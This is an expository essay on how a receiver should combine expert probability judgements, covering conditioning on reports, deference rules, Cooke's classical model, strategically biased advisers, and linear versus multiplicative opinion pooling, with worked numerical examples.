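French's rule, Lindley's model and the joint likelihood for two experts all start from the receiver's probability that an expert would state a particular number. Most people have no such probability. Suppose a dinner guest who describes himself as a wine expert gives a probability of 0.7 that the bottle on the table will taste better in ten years. The receiver needs to know how probable she thought it was, just before he spoke, that he would say 0.7 if the wine will improve, and how probable if it won't. If she knows little about wine and met him an hour ago, she probably has no answer. Even if he rounds to one decimal place, he could say eleven different numbers, so she needs ten probabilities for each case, or twenty for this bottle. The next bottle may need twenty more. If another guest tells her that the expert is bad at judging white wines, she needs probabilities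 for that remark too.

### Four objections to conditioning on reports

In *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, Roussos (2020) raises four objections to conditioning as a way of learning from experts. Roussos is thinking mainly of policymakers who have good reason to trust the advice they get from scientists.

One objection is that finding the likelihoods takes a lot of work. A Bayesian can reply that nobody has to do the calculation. People catch balls without doing trigonometry, and a receiver might likewise reach the right credence without working out a likelihood. Roussos accepts this as a defence of a theory that interprets rational behaviour, but a policymaker who asks what to believe needs a procedure she can carry out. The analogy is also limited, because people learn to catch by missing many balls and seeing where each one went, and few receivers have had that much practice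 with any one expert.

The receiver may also never have thought about the event. Roussos imagines someone in London who opens a weather app and finds a 30 per cent probability of a hurricane on Thursday. She had no prior for a hurricane, let alone for a report of 30 per cent. The best reply is that her probability for a hurricane given the report can come from a standing policy of believing the weather service, which covers events she has never considered. Roussos grants that this policy could give her a probability of 0.3 for the hurricane, but it doesn't settle how worried she should be about her car. For that she needs earlier credences that connect hurricanes with everything else she cares about.

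Roussos then asks why someone who knows nothing about hurricanes should let her prior affect the answer at all. A Bayesian can say that if she trusts the app enough, her likelihoods will outweigh her prior. That is true but hard to act on. Suppose she would have given a London hurricane a probability of 1 in 10,000. To reach 0.3, she must think the app about 4,300 times as likely to forecast 30 per cent if a hurricane is coming as if it isn't. If she thinks it only 400 times as likely, she reaches 0.04, and few people could tell by introspection which of those two figures is theirs.

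The remaining objection is that French's rule uses the expert's 0.3 only to identify what the receiver heard. Roussos thinks that a good expert's testimony differs from other evidence because it contains a number that her own credence ought to be close to. Bayesians reply that the rule lets her respond to the particular expert and circumstances. Roussos answers that her assessment of the expert makes little difference when the expert is speaking about his own field and has said nothing to raise doubts. But this is right only for experts whose numbers she would adopt anyway. The moderately good forecaster in Lindley's example says nothing suspicious, and she should still move to 0.75 when he says 0.67.

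### Deference as a rule of revision

Roussos's alternative borrows from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who imagined someone looking at a piece of cloth by candlelight. She comes away with credences of 0.7 that it is green, 0.25 that it is blue and 0.05 that it is violet. No sentence captures exactly what she saw, so she has nothing to condition on. Jeffrey's rule takes her new credences in the colours as given and works out the rest:

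Q(Y) = Σ P(Y | X) × Q(X)

where P is her old credence, Q is her new one, and the sum covers the possible colours X. The rule assumes that the experience has not changed her credence in Y given each colour.

Roussos treats an expert's report in the same way, as a constraint that the receiver's new credences must meet. The receiver doesn't need a probability for the report. If a trusted forecaster says 0.6 for rain, she sets her credence in rain to 0.6. If her probability of being late for work is 0.5 when it rains and 0.1 when it doesn't, her credence in being late becomes 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.34.

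The same approach works for reports that she could condition on only if she had a prior for the expert's exact words. In one of Roussos's examples, Eva has a family history of ovarian cancer and puts her lifetime risk at 0.04. A doctor tells her that the risk is 0.23 for patients with a certain genetic mutation and still about 0.04 for those without it. One person in 1,000 has the mutation, and the doctor has told Eva nothing about whether she has it. So Eva adopts the two conditional probabilities, keeps her credence in having the mutation at 0.001, and gets an overall risk of 0.0402. Her credence that she will get cancer barely changes until her test result arrives, when it may rise to 0.23.

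Roussos's method also covers the hurricane. Suppose the woman in London had expected either rain or sunshine, with a credence of 0.5 in each. She now adds a hurricane as a third possibility, gives it 0.3, and divides the other 0.7 in the old proportions, so rain and sunshine get 0.35 each. The method doesn't always give a complete answer. If the app had made her think about temperature for the first time, by giving a 60 per cent probability of a warm day, she still wouldn't know how probable a warm and rainy day was.

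Roussos admits that the method fails when experts contradict each other. A receiver can satisfy both an expert who says "above 0.5" and one who says "below 0.6". But if they say 0.4 and 0.7 and she defers to each in turn, she ends up with whichever number she heard last. The method also applies only once she has decided that an expert deserves deference, and she does not know whether the man at dinner does.

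### Counting past reports

If the expert has a record, the receiver can get her likelihoods by counting. She separates the cases in which the event happened from those in which it didn't, and works out how often he gave each probability in each group. Suppose she has 40 of a forecaster's old forecasts, 10 for days that turned out wet and 30 for days that turned out dry.

| He said | Before wet days | Before dry days | Likelihood ratio | Rough 95 per cent range |
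|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 of 10 | 18 of 30 | 0.17 | 0.03 to 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 30 | 1 | 0.3 to 3 |
| 0.8 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 30 | 6 | 1.8 to 20 |

The ratio for 0.8 is 6/10 divided by 3/30, which is 6. If she forgot to divide by the size of each group, she would compare six wet days with three dry ones and get 2. Those are the odds of rain after he says 0.8 in a place where a quarter of days are wet. If he moves to a wetter town and keeps his forecasting habits, the odds will be higher than 2, but the ratio will still be 6.

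Forty forecasts leave these ratios very uncertain. If he had said 0.8 before two dry days instead of three, the ratio would be 9, and with four it would be 4.5. From a prior of 0.25, the range in the last row would give her a posterior between 0.38 and 0.87. With 400 forecasts in the same proportions, the range for 0.8 would shrink to between 4.1 and 8.7.

For today's forecast, she can again average over her uncertainty about his habits. If she initially treated every possible set of habits as equally probable, this amounts to adding one to each count in the table. The ratio for 0.8 becomes 7/13 divided by 4/33, or about 4.4, and her probability of rain rises from 0.25 to 0.60 instead of 0.67. Adding one to each count also protects her from gaps in the record. If he had never said 0.8 before a dry day, the raw counts would make her certain of rain the next time he said it, whereas the adjusted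 ratio would be about 18.

A record can also show how informative a badly calibrated forecaster is. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, invent two forecasters who each forecast the chance of rain on 1,000 days, half of them wet. Each forecaster uses each of ten probabilities, from 5 to 95 per cent, on 100 days. The table shows three of the ten.

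| Forecast | First man: wet days in 100 | Likelihood ratio | Second man: wet days in 100 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 55% | 55 | 1.2 | 99 | 99 |
| 95% | 95 | 19 | 99 | 99 |

The first man is perfectly calibrated and the second is badly miscalibrated, yet the second has the better average Brier penalty (0.09 against 0.17, where the worst possible is 1). Nane and Cooke regard this as a defect of such scores. But a receiver who has the table should much prefer the second man, because any of his forecasts makes her almost certain about the weather.

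### Cooke's classical model

Many experts have no record on the question at issue, because people tend to consult experts about things that nobody can measure, such as how much of a poison kills a human being. In Roger Cooke's classical model, the analyst creates a record by asking the experts other questions from their field, to which the analyst knows the answers or soon will. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) explains how the model works.

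For each unknown quantity, an expert states three values: one that he thinks the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, one with a 50 per cent chance and one with a 95 per cent chance. If he is accurate, 5 per cent of the true answers should fall below his lowest value, 45 per cent in each of the two middle intervals, and 5 per cent above his highest. The analyst compares these shares, p, with the actual shares, s, over N test questions by calculating

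2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and then finds the probability that an accurate expert would do at least this badly by chance. That probability is his accuracy score.

Suppose two experts each answer ten test questions. The first expert's four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers, which gives a score of 0.83. The second expert's contain 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six answers fall outside a range that should have contained nine in ten, and the score is 0.002.

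The analyst also scores how informative each expert is, meaning how tightly his distributions concentrate compared with a flat one. An expert's weight is the product of his accuracy and information scores, or zero if his accuracy score falls below a cutoff. The analyst then uses these weights to average the experts' distributions. Accuracy affects the weights more than informativeness does, because experts on a panel usually differ much more in accuracy score than in information score. The second expert above would have to be about 460 times as informative as the first to match his weight. The cutoff is meant to encourage honesty, because with it an expert who answers many questions can expect the most weight if he states what he really believes.

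Cooke called the model "classical", in contrast to Bayesian models, because the accuracy score resembles a classical hypothesis test. Cooke and Goossens say a Bayesian would need a joint distribution over the unknown quantities, the answers to the test questions and everything the experts might say about both. They add that a group of rational people is not itself a rational individual with a prior to update. In their scheme, the group agrees on the method before seeing the result, and no member has to adopt the result as a personal credence.

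The classical model also never adjusts an expert's numbers. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, prefer "statistical accuracy" to "calibration" because engineers took "calibration" to mean that the analyst adjusts experts like instruments. Lindley's receiver does adjust them, so she would value the second rain forecaster highly, while the classical model would give him almost no weight.

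### How well the weights work

By 2008, analysts had used the model with 45 panels and 521 experts, on subjects including nuclear accidents, volcanoes and banking. Cooke and Goossens compared the weighted combination with an equal-weight average and with the best single expert, scoring each by accuracy multiplied by information. The weighted combination beat both in 27 panels. In another 15, it gave all the weight to the best expert. The best expert beat both combinations in two panels, and equal weights won in one.

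But weights fitted to a set of questions will naturally do well on those same questions. Robert Clemen therefore left out one question at a time, set the weights using the others, and predicted the missing answer. Colson and Cooke report that performance weights beat equal weights in only 9 of Clemen's 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Two other critics, Lin and Cheng, found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

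Cooke objects that leaving out one question is unfair to performance weights. Suppose a coin lands heads and tails equally often, and one expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 while another gives it 0.2. If each expert's weight is proportional to the probability he gave to the whole series of tosses, the two get equal weight, and their average for tails is 0.5. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert's weight becomes four times the second's, and the average for tails drops to 0.32. The analyst then tests the combination on the tail he removed. This is a good objection to Clemen's test, but the example also shows how much the weights can depend on a single answer.

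Colson and Cooke instead used 80 per cent of the questions to set the weights and the rest to test them, trying every possible split in 33 later studies. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good. Their advantage came from being about twice as informative, since their accuracy score was only about three quarters of the equal-weight score. So the result favours performance weights only for someone who accepts this way of trading accuracy for information. Many of the studies had only ten questions, which left two for each test, and in the San Diego study equal weights did better however many questions were used to set the performance weights.

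Performance weights can help only if some experts really are better than others. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Nane and Cooke tested whether such differences were due to luck by shuffling the answers among the experts on each panel 1,000 times. In 36 of 49 panels, the best real expert's accuracy score was higher than the best score in a typical shuffle. If the experts were interchangeable, a result like that would occur less than once in a thousand times. But experts can also all be wrong together, and no set of weights can correct an error that everyone on the panel has made. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts, differences between questions explained 55 per cent of the variation in where the truth fell within the experts' distributions,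 and differences between experts explained less than 2 per cent.

How experts state their opinions may matter more than how the analyst weights them. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, took an equal-weight combination of the experts' single best estimates as their baseline. Combining the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and taking the median improved on this baseline by 46 per cent, and weighting the experts by performance raised the improvement to 65 per cent. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, advises against combining single estimates at all, because their errors are sometimes so large that adding more experts makes the average worse, whereas adding experts who give distributions helps.

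Most of this evidence comes from people who developed or use the model. *A many-designs study of 516 algorithms* (König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison that did not test Cooke's method, but it is less encouraging about weighting in general. It found few features of the algorithms that predicted how well they combined forecasts. The main exception was the use of past outcomes, which was associated with greater accuracy in politics and climate, so such a record does seem worth having, however it is used.

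### Experts with something to gain

An expert may know the answer and have a reason to say something else. The receiver's likelihoods then have to account for the expert's motives as well as the expert's knowledge.

Suppose an honest forecaster says 0.8 before 80 per cent of wet days and 20 per cent of dry ones, and 0.2 on all other days. His 0.8 has a likelihood ratio of 4. Now suppose he sells umbrellas and says 0.8 on half the days when he would honestly have said 0.2. He then says 0.8 before 90 per cent of wet days and 60 per cent of dry ones, so the ratio falls to 1.5. A receiver who starts at 0.5 and hears 0.8 should go up only to 0.6. If she hears 0.2, she should go down to 0.2, as she would with the honest forecaster, because he still says 0.2 only when he honestly would.

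An expert may respond to the receiver's distrust by exaggerating more. In Crawford and Sobel's model of advice, the expert knows the truth exactly but wants the receiver to act somewhat differently than she would if she knew it. Valsecchi explains that he can't credibly tell her the exact truth, because if she took a precise figure at face value, he would gain by shifting it. In equilibrium he can tell her only which of a limited number of ranges contains the truth. He can be more precise if their interests are closer.

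The receiver may not know the forecaster's motives. If she thinks there is a 0.3 probability that he shades his forecasts as the umbrella seller does, and that he is otherwise honest, her averaged likelihoods for a forecast of 0.8 are 0.83 if it rains and 0.32 if it stays dry. The ratio is 2.6, which raises her probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.72. If the day then turns out dry, her probability that he shades his forecasts rises from 0.3 to 0.56. Valsecchi describes a model of Sobel's in which the adviser may be a "friend" or an "enemy" and the receiver can check each piece of advice afterwards. Both kinds of adviser can then benefit from building a reputation for truthfulness, so a run of honest reports is weaker evidence of good motives than it seems.

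Valsecchi reports Krishna and Morgan's result that a receiver always gains by consulting a second adviser with the opposite bias, although she never learns everything the two advisers know.

Motives also limit what the receiver can learn from old forecasts. If the man began selling umbrellas last week, his 0.8 today is weaker evidence than she would infer from the 40 forecasts she found.

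## Averaging and multiplying probabilities

A receiver who can't work out how likely a forecaster was to say 0.8 may want a rule that uses only his probability and her own. Averaging and multiplying are the best-known such rules. If her probability of rain is 0.7 and his is 0.8, an equal average gives 0.75. To multiply, she takes the product of their probabilities for rain (0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56) and the product of their probabilities for a dry day (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06), then scales both so that they sum to 1. Her new probability of rain is 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90.

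Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, use the same two numbers in an election example. Some polls have made you 70 per cent confident that most voters favour a certain party, and you meet a rational person who is 80 per cent confident. If she has seen your polls and some others, you should move to 80 per cent. If she has seen entirely different polls, you should go above 80 per cent, because together you have more data pointing the same way. Multiplying gives exactly the right answer in the second case if you both started at 50 per cent and the two sets of polls are independent given how people will vote.

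Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) point out in *Every pooling rule has its world* that averaging is right in a different situation, when two numbers describe alternative cases and only one case applies. Suppose a woman has forgotten whether her cousin's wedding tomorrow is in Leeds or York. Forecasters give rain a probability of 0.7 in Leeds and 0.8 in York. If she thinks the two places are equally likely, her probability of rain at the wedding is 0.75. But when she and a forecaster both give probabilities for Leeds, this argument supports averaging only if she thinks one of them has the right view of the weather and doesn't know which.

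### When averaging agrees with conditioning

Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, derive the formula mentioned earlier, which needs only the receiver's own credence p and the report m that she expects:

new credence = p + w(q − m)

Any other kind of formula would be incoherent for some spread of reports. If he were certain to say m, she would learn nothing from hearing it, so a graph of her new credence against his report must pass through the point (m, p). If he will instead say one of two numbers, one below m and one above, with an average of m, then her two possible new credences must average p. The point (m, p) therefore lies on the straight line between the two corresponding points on the graph. This holds for every such pair of numbers, so the whole graph is a straight line with slope w.

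The line's two endpoints also determine it. *On the Proofs of the Predictive Synthesis Formula* (2024) notes that she can therefore state what her credence would be if he said 1 and if he said 0, instead of stating p and m. The weight w is the difference between those two credences.

If she expects him, on average, to report her own probability, m equals p and the formula becomes (1 − w)p + wq, which is a weighted average of their probabilities. With p at 0.7 and w at 0.5, his report of 0.8 raises her probability to 0.75. If she had expected 0.6 from him, the same report would raise it to 0.80, and if she had expected 0.9, it would lower it to 0.65. She should therefore compare his number with the one she expected from him, rather than with her own as an averager does.

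Romeijn (2020), in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, finds it natural for someone who averages her probability with another person's to expect his to equal hers. If she trusted him and expected a different number, she would already have changed her own. This is reasonable if she has no evidence that he lacks. But suppose half the days in her town are wet, and she has reached a probability of 0.7 for rain by reading a barometer that he hasn't seen. Unless his evidence is perfect, she should expect his probability to be closer to 0.5 than hers is. So the assumption tends to fail when each person knows something the other doesn't.

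Romeijn also works out the likelihoods that averaging requires. A receiver who goes from 0.7 to 0.75 must think the forecaster 9/7 times as likely to say 0.8 before a wet day as before a dry one. A neighbour who starts at 0.4 and averages goes to 0.6 on the same report, which requires a ratio of 9/4. Both can be coherent only if their opinions about the forecaster differ in a way that happens to match their opinions about the rain.

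Romeijn is mainly interested in the meaning of the weight, which writers on averaging usually describe only as a degree of trust. He connects it with a quantity from the theory of juries, the probability that a juror votes for a claim if it is true minus the probability that he votes for it if it is false. For example, if a forecaster only ever says 1 or 0, and a receiver whose probability of rain is 0.7 gives him a weight of 0.5, she must think he says 1 before 85 per cent of wet days and 35 per cent of dry ones, a difference of 0.5. She could check those figures against his record, which she can't do with a feeling of trust.

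### The argument that averaging is incoherent

Several philosophers have argued that averaging usually conflicts with conditioning. Romeijn discusses a version that Richard Bradley published in 2018. For a receiver and one expert, the argument needs four premises:

- They started from the same prior, and each has since conditioned on new evidence.
- She knows this, so she would adopt whatever probability he would have if he also knew her evidence.
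- Each may have learned something that the other hasn't.
- She averages their numbers, with weights that don't depend on what he says.

Suppose he might find out for certain that tomorrow will be dry. His probability of rain would then be 0. None of her evidence could raise the probability above 0, so she should go to 0 as well. A weighted average of her 0.7 and his 0 is 0 only if his number has all the weight. But then she must also adopt his 0.8 on other days, and so ignore any evidence she has that he lacks.

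The same problem arises with experts who never give a probability of 0 or 1. Someone who knew only what the two people originally shared would adopt either person's probability if they heard only that one. By Gallow's theorem about two experts, no fixed compromise between the two probabilities is therefore coherent unless the two people are certain to agree.

Katie Steele's 2012 argument, which Romeijn also summarizes, is about how people's evidence is related. In the election example, the right way to combine 0.7 and 0.8 can depend on whether the polls overlap. An average uses only the numbers and their weights, so someone has to judge the overlap before choosing the weights. Steele concludes that a pooling rule is appropriate only relative to a context.

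Defenders of averaging mostly reject the first two premises. Romeijn treats the other person as a peer to whom the receiver doesn't defer, and suggests that a common prior and full deference may be too strict or even unrealistic. Without those premises, a Bayesian can always find likelihoods that reproduce a given average, even with several advisers. Averaging can therefore be coherent, but the receiver still needs a reason to hold those particular likelihoods, and most receivers would hold them only because they had already decided to average. Bradley's argument also doesn't settle the case of peers who share all their evidence, where the argument for equal weight is most plausible.

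Averaging can also be defended without relying on coherence. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an automated forecaster that makes five independent attempts at each question, and proves that the Brier penalty of the plain average is never higher than the average penalty of the separate attempts. If two forecasts of rain are 0.7 and 0.8, their average penalty is 0.065 if it rains and 0.565 if it stays dry, while the penalty for 0.75 is 0.0625 or 0.5625. The reduction always equals the variance of the forecasts, which is 0.0025 here but would be 0.09 for forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8.

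This makes averaging a safe choice for someone who would otherwise pick a forecaster at random. It doesn't show that the average will beat the better of the two forecasters, or a rule that gives a probability more extreme than both of theirs. Such a rule is riskier, since a forecast of 0.90 receives a penalty of 0.81 if the day is dry.

### Order and independence

An averager's final credence can depend on the order in which she meets people. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of someone with credence 0.3 who meets one peer at 0.5 and another at 0.8. If she meets the peer at 0.5 first, she moves to 0.4 and then to 0.6. If she meets the peer at 0.8 first, she moves to 0.55 and then to 0.525. If she meets both together and averages all three numbers, she ends at 0.533.

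She can avoid this by giving the second person she meets a weight of 1/3 instead of 1/2, which takes her to 0.533 in either order. But she then has to remember how many people have already contributed to each of her opinions. If she multiplies instead, she doesn't need to keep count, and she ends at 0.63 in either order because the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

Averaging can also make events dependent when everyone considers them independent. In another of their examples, two people assign probabilities to two coin tosses. One gives each coin a 1/3 probability of landing heads, the other says 2/3, and both regard the tosses as independent. The table shows the effect of averaging on their probabilities for the four outcomes.

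| Outcome | First person | Second person | Average | Multiplied and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 4/36 | 16/36 | 10/36 | 9/36 |
| Heads, then tails | 8/36 | 8/36 | 8/36 | 9/36 |
| Tails, then heads | 8/36 | 8/36 | 8/36 | 9/36 |
| Two tails | 16/36 | 4/36 | 10/36 | 9/36 |

After averaging, each person gives the second coin a probability of 1/2 of landing heads. If the first coin then lands heads, that probability rises to 5/9, even though neither person originally thought one toss was evidence about the other. If they multiply instead, the probability stays at 1/2.

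Averaging's answer of 5/9 is sometimes right, although Easwaran and colleagues count it against the method. Suppose a receiver thinks that exactly one of the two people understands the coins, with each equally likely to be that person. When the first coin lands heads, her probability that the second person understands them rises to 2/3. Her probability of another head is then 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. As with French's tipster, the first event is evidence about whom to believe. The averaged figures are wrong for her only if she thinks both people have some evidence about the coins.

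One point in favour of averaging is that it treats every proposition separately. McConway and Wagner independently proved that weighted averages are the only rules on which a proposition's new probability depends solely on the probabilities people gave to that proposition. Easwaran and colleagues think a good rule should not have this property. They imagine two spectators at a race between three horses, A, B and C. If both give every horse 1/3, neither should change. But suppose each has separate, strong evidence that B beat C, so both give A 1/3, B almost 2/3 and C almost nothing. Each should now become more confident of B, and since C has almost no probability to lose, A's must fall. Multiplying leaves A at 1/3 in the first case and lowers it to about 0.2 in the second, although both spectators gave A 1/3 in both cases.

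### The likelihoods behind multiplying

George Boole published the multiplying formula in 1857, in work on testimony. Easwaran and colleagues revived it under the name "upco", short for "updating on the credences of others". They accept that conditioning is correct for anyone who has the necessary likelihoods, and offer upco as a shortcut for people who don't.

In odds, the rule is simply

new odds = her odds × his odds

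Someone who multiplies therefore treats the odds of his report as its likelihood ratio. A report of 0.8 has odds of 4, so she must think him four times as likely to say it if A is true as if A is false. Easwaran and colleagues show one way this could happen. Suppose he rounds to the nearest tenth, and she thinks the probability that he says q is proportional to q if A is true and to 1 − q if A is false. She then gives his saying 0.8 a probability of 8/55 if A is true and 2/55 if A is false. Many other likelihoods give the same ratios. She might think he is so cautious that he almost always says something near 0.5, as long as she also thinks he is four times as likely to say 0.8 when A is true as when A is false.

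The receiver can use the same likelihoods whatever her own credence is, so two people who multiply can agree completely about a forecaster while disagreeing about the rain. She also doesn't have to expect the forecaster to share her view. With the likelihoods above, a receiver whose credence is 0.7 expects a report of 0.58 on average.

In Lindley's model, multiplying is correct when the slope is 1 and the midpoint is 0.5. The moderately good forecaster in Lindley's example had a slope of 1.6. When he reports 0.67, a receiver who starts at 0.5 and multiplies ends at 0.67, but she should reach 0.75. Easwaran and colleagues allow for this by raising the forecaster's odds to a power. With a power of 2, a report of 0.8 takes a receiver from 0.5 to 0.94. They call this effect curious because she respects his opinion but thinks his evidence deserves more confidence than he gives it. It seems less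 curious if the forecaster is too cautious, as he is in Lindley's example.

### Going beyond both credences

People often object to multiplying because the result can fall outside the range of the two original probabilities. Easwaran and colleagues call this "synergy" and regard it as an advantage. If two friends are each 0.6 confident that Montevideo is the capital of Uruguay rather than Paraguay, multiplying raises both to 0.69. For the two doctors at 0.97 and 0.96, it gives 0.998. Averaging would leave the friends at 0.6, as if neither had learned anything from the other's agreement.

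Some writers on pooling require a group whose members all give the same probability to adopt that probability. This is sensible for a committee reporting its members' shared opinion. Easwaran and colleagues reject this requirement for updating, because it would mean that agreement could never be evidence.

They also point out that multiplying matches the standard results about juries. Suppose each juror is right 80 per cent of the time, and represent a vote for a claim as a credence of 0.8 and a vote against it as 0.2. When the credences are multiplied, opposite votes cancel, so a unanimous vote of ten jurors supports the claim exactly as strongly as a vote of 1,010 to 1,000. Averaging gives 0.8 for the unanimous jury and 0.501 for the divided one. Given these assumptions, the unanimous verdict should be no more convincing than the divided one, though most people feel that it is. However,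 a vote of 1,010 to 1,000 would be a good reason to doubt that the jurors were 80 per cent reliable.

All these results assume that people's errors are independent. The doctors shouldn't move to 0.998 if both took the dosage from the same misprinted table. Multiplying also gives the wrong answer when people have already updated on each other's opinions. If someone at 0.8 meets two peers who are each at 0.6, she should move to 0.90. But suppose the two peers have already met and moved each other to 0.69. If she multiplies her odds by both of theirs, she reaches 0.95 because she has counted each peer's original opinion twice.

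### The neutral point

Multiplying treats 0.5 as no evidence either way, anything higher as evidence for A and anything lower as evidence against it, which can be badly wrong. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew imagine three epidemiologists who put the probability that polio will be eradicated by 2030 at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. Multiplying gives 0.47, but if all three had started at 0.1 and then found separate evidence, dividing out the shared starting point would give 0.99.

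With more than two possibilities, the neutral point depends on how the receiver divides them up. Suppose she has no idea when Bob's birthday is, so she gives each day a probability of 1/365. Alice tells her that it is either April 8th or April 9th, with a probability of 0.5 for each. If the receiver considers only whether it is April 8th, Alice's 0.5 counts as neutral, and the receiver stays at 1/365. If she multiplies her probability for each day of the year by Alice's and rescales the results to sum to 1, she correctly goes to 1/2.

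A person should multiply probabilities only at the level of detail to which the other person's opinion is sensitive, and she has to judge what that level is. Easwaran and colleagues describe a hiker who sees a distant tree and gives 0.6 to beech, 0.1 to elm, 0.1 to fir and 0.2 to spruce. Her companion is the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wrote that he couldn't tell a beech from an elm. He gives 0.3 each to beech, elm and fir, and 0.1 to spruce. She should ignore how he divides his probability between beech and elm, but he can presumably recognize a conifer. So she multiplies only their probabilities for a deciduous tree, 0.7 and 0.6, which gives 0.78 after normalizing. She keeps her own view of how likely a deciduous tree is to be a beech, so her probability for beech becomes 0.67.

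### Opinions about a chance

Multiplying is best justified when two people have opinions about a chance. Morris proved in *Combining Expert Judgments* that a receiver who consults a calibrated expert about a continuous quantity should multiply the expert's probability assessment by her own prior and rescale the result. Each person's assessment is a curve showing how probable they consider each value of the quantity.

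Suppose the receiver and an expert both start by treating every value of θ, a drawing pin's chance of landing point up, as equally probable. The receiver sees the pin land point up in 3 of 4 throws, so her probability curve for θ is proportional to θ³(1−θ). The expert sees it land point up in 6 of 8 other throws, so his is proportional to θ⁶(1−θ)². The product of the two is proportional to θ⁹(1−θ)³, which is the curve of someone who started the same way and saw the pin land point up in 9 of 12 throws.

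| Opinion about the pin | Probability of point up on the next throw | Standard deviation of θ |
|---|---|---|
| Hers, after 3 in 4 | 0.667 | 0.18 |
| His, after 6 in 8 | 0.700 | 0.14 |
| The two curves multiplied | 0.714 | 0.12 |
| The two curves averaged | 0.683 | 0.16 |

Both saw the pin land point up on three quarters of their throws. If he averaged the curves, learning her results would make him less sure of θ, even though they agree with his own.

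The problem with averaging is easier to see when the results differ. Pettigrew and Weisberg describe two people who each toss a coin 20 times, one getting 5 heads and the other 15. The average of their curves has humps near a quarter and three quarters. Someone who had seen all 40 tosses, with 20 heads, would have a curve with a single peak at a half, and multiplying the two curves gives exactly that.

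These results apply to the curves, not to forecasts of the next throw. Multiplying the pin forecasts of 0.667 and 0.700 would give 0.82, but the correct forecast is 0.714. Each person's evidence concerns θ, and the two people's evidence would not become independent if we knew how the next throw will land. For forecasts of single throws, something close to an average is correct, as in Dawid and colleagues' formula.

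Franz Dietrich proved a more general version of the result in 2010, which Pettigrew and Weisberg explain. It requires the two people's evidence to be independent given each value of the chance, and both people must let the chances determine how probable their evidence was. The other person must also have started with a flat curve, or the receiver must know his starting curve so that she can divide it out.

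If she doesn't know his starting curve, multiplying mixes it into her own. Suppose that before throwing the pin, he already leaned towards low values of θ, as he would have after seeing one throw land point down. Multiplying then gives her the curve for 9 in 13, which lowers her forecast for the next throw from 0.714 to 0.667. Pettigrew and Weisberg think she may welcome this if she respects his judgment, because his initial leaning could reflect some insight she lacks. But she may equally regard it as a prejudice, in which case multiplying has wrongly added a throw to her evidence.

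Pettigrew and Weisberg use the same reasoning to answer the objection that Easwaran and colleagues' likelihoods can look arbitrary. When someone starts with a flat curve and conditions on data, his final curve has the same shape as the likelihood of that data. The receiver doesn't know what he saw, but she can learn from his opinion everything about it that matters for θ. So when she multiplies her curve by his, she conditions on his opinion and, in effect, on his data.

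Gallow's theorem rules out a compromise but not multiplying. The parent who could adopt either teacher's probability about the cookie was multiplying when they went to 0.78 on hearing 0.6 and 0.7 together.

### Pushing averages towards 0 or 1

Forecasting tournaments collect probabilities from many people for each question. To combine them into a single number, researchers often multiply the average log-odds by a factor. As Tammet and colleagues explain, a factor of 1 gives an average, and with two forecasters a factor of 2 gives the multiplying rule. For forecasts of 0.7 and 0.8, a factor of 1 gives 0.75, a factor of 1.5 gives 0.84 and a factor of 2 gives 0.90. Using a factor above 1 is called "extremizing". Tammet and colleagues cite two 2014 studies, by Baron and colleagues and by Satopää and colleagues, in which extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments.

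The formula for correlated experts suggests how large the factor should be. If the receiver starts at 0.5 and would adopt any one of the forecasts after hearing it alone, the factor should equal the number of independent forecasters who would together provide as much information as the group. For ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.5, this is about 1.8.

The factor should be smaller when forecasters are overconfident. In one case that Tammet and colleagues analyse, two forecasters have independent evidence, but each multiplies their log-odds by k. The receiver should then multiply the average of the reported log-odds by 2/k. If both forecasters double their log-odds, the factor is 1, so a plain average is exactly right even though the evidence is independent. If both halve them, the factor is 4, which would turn reports of 0.7 and 0.8 into 0.99.

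A receiver who has averaged probabilities instead of log-odds has a further reason to push the result away from 0.5. Suppose two people should both be at 0.9, but one errs upwards and the other downwards by one unit of log-odds. They say 0.96 and 0.77, which average to 0.86. Near 0 or 1, an error towards the middle changes the probability more than an error of the same size in log-odds towards the end of the scale, so averages of probabilities tend to be too close to 0.5.

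A receiver who doesn't know how the forecasters' evidence is related might choose the factor that does best in the worst case. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) studies this problem with a slightly different rule, which pushes the average away from the prior:

new estimate = average + (d − 1) × (average − prior)

When the experts' evidence is independent in the way the analysis assumes, the best d is the number of experts, which means adding up all their changes from the prior. The value with the best worst-case guarantee is smaller, because it must also do reasonably well when their evidence overlaps. According to the thesis, this smaller value is consistent with Satopää and Ungar's 2015 empirical results.

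This rule doesn't always push towards 0 or 1. With d at 1.5, forecasts of 0.7 and 0.8 combine to give 0.875 if the prior was 0.5. If the prior was 0.8, they give 0.725, because their average of 0.75 is below the prior and is therefore evidence against rain.

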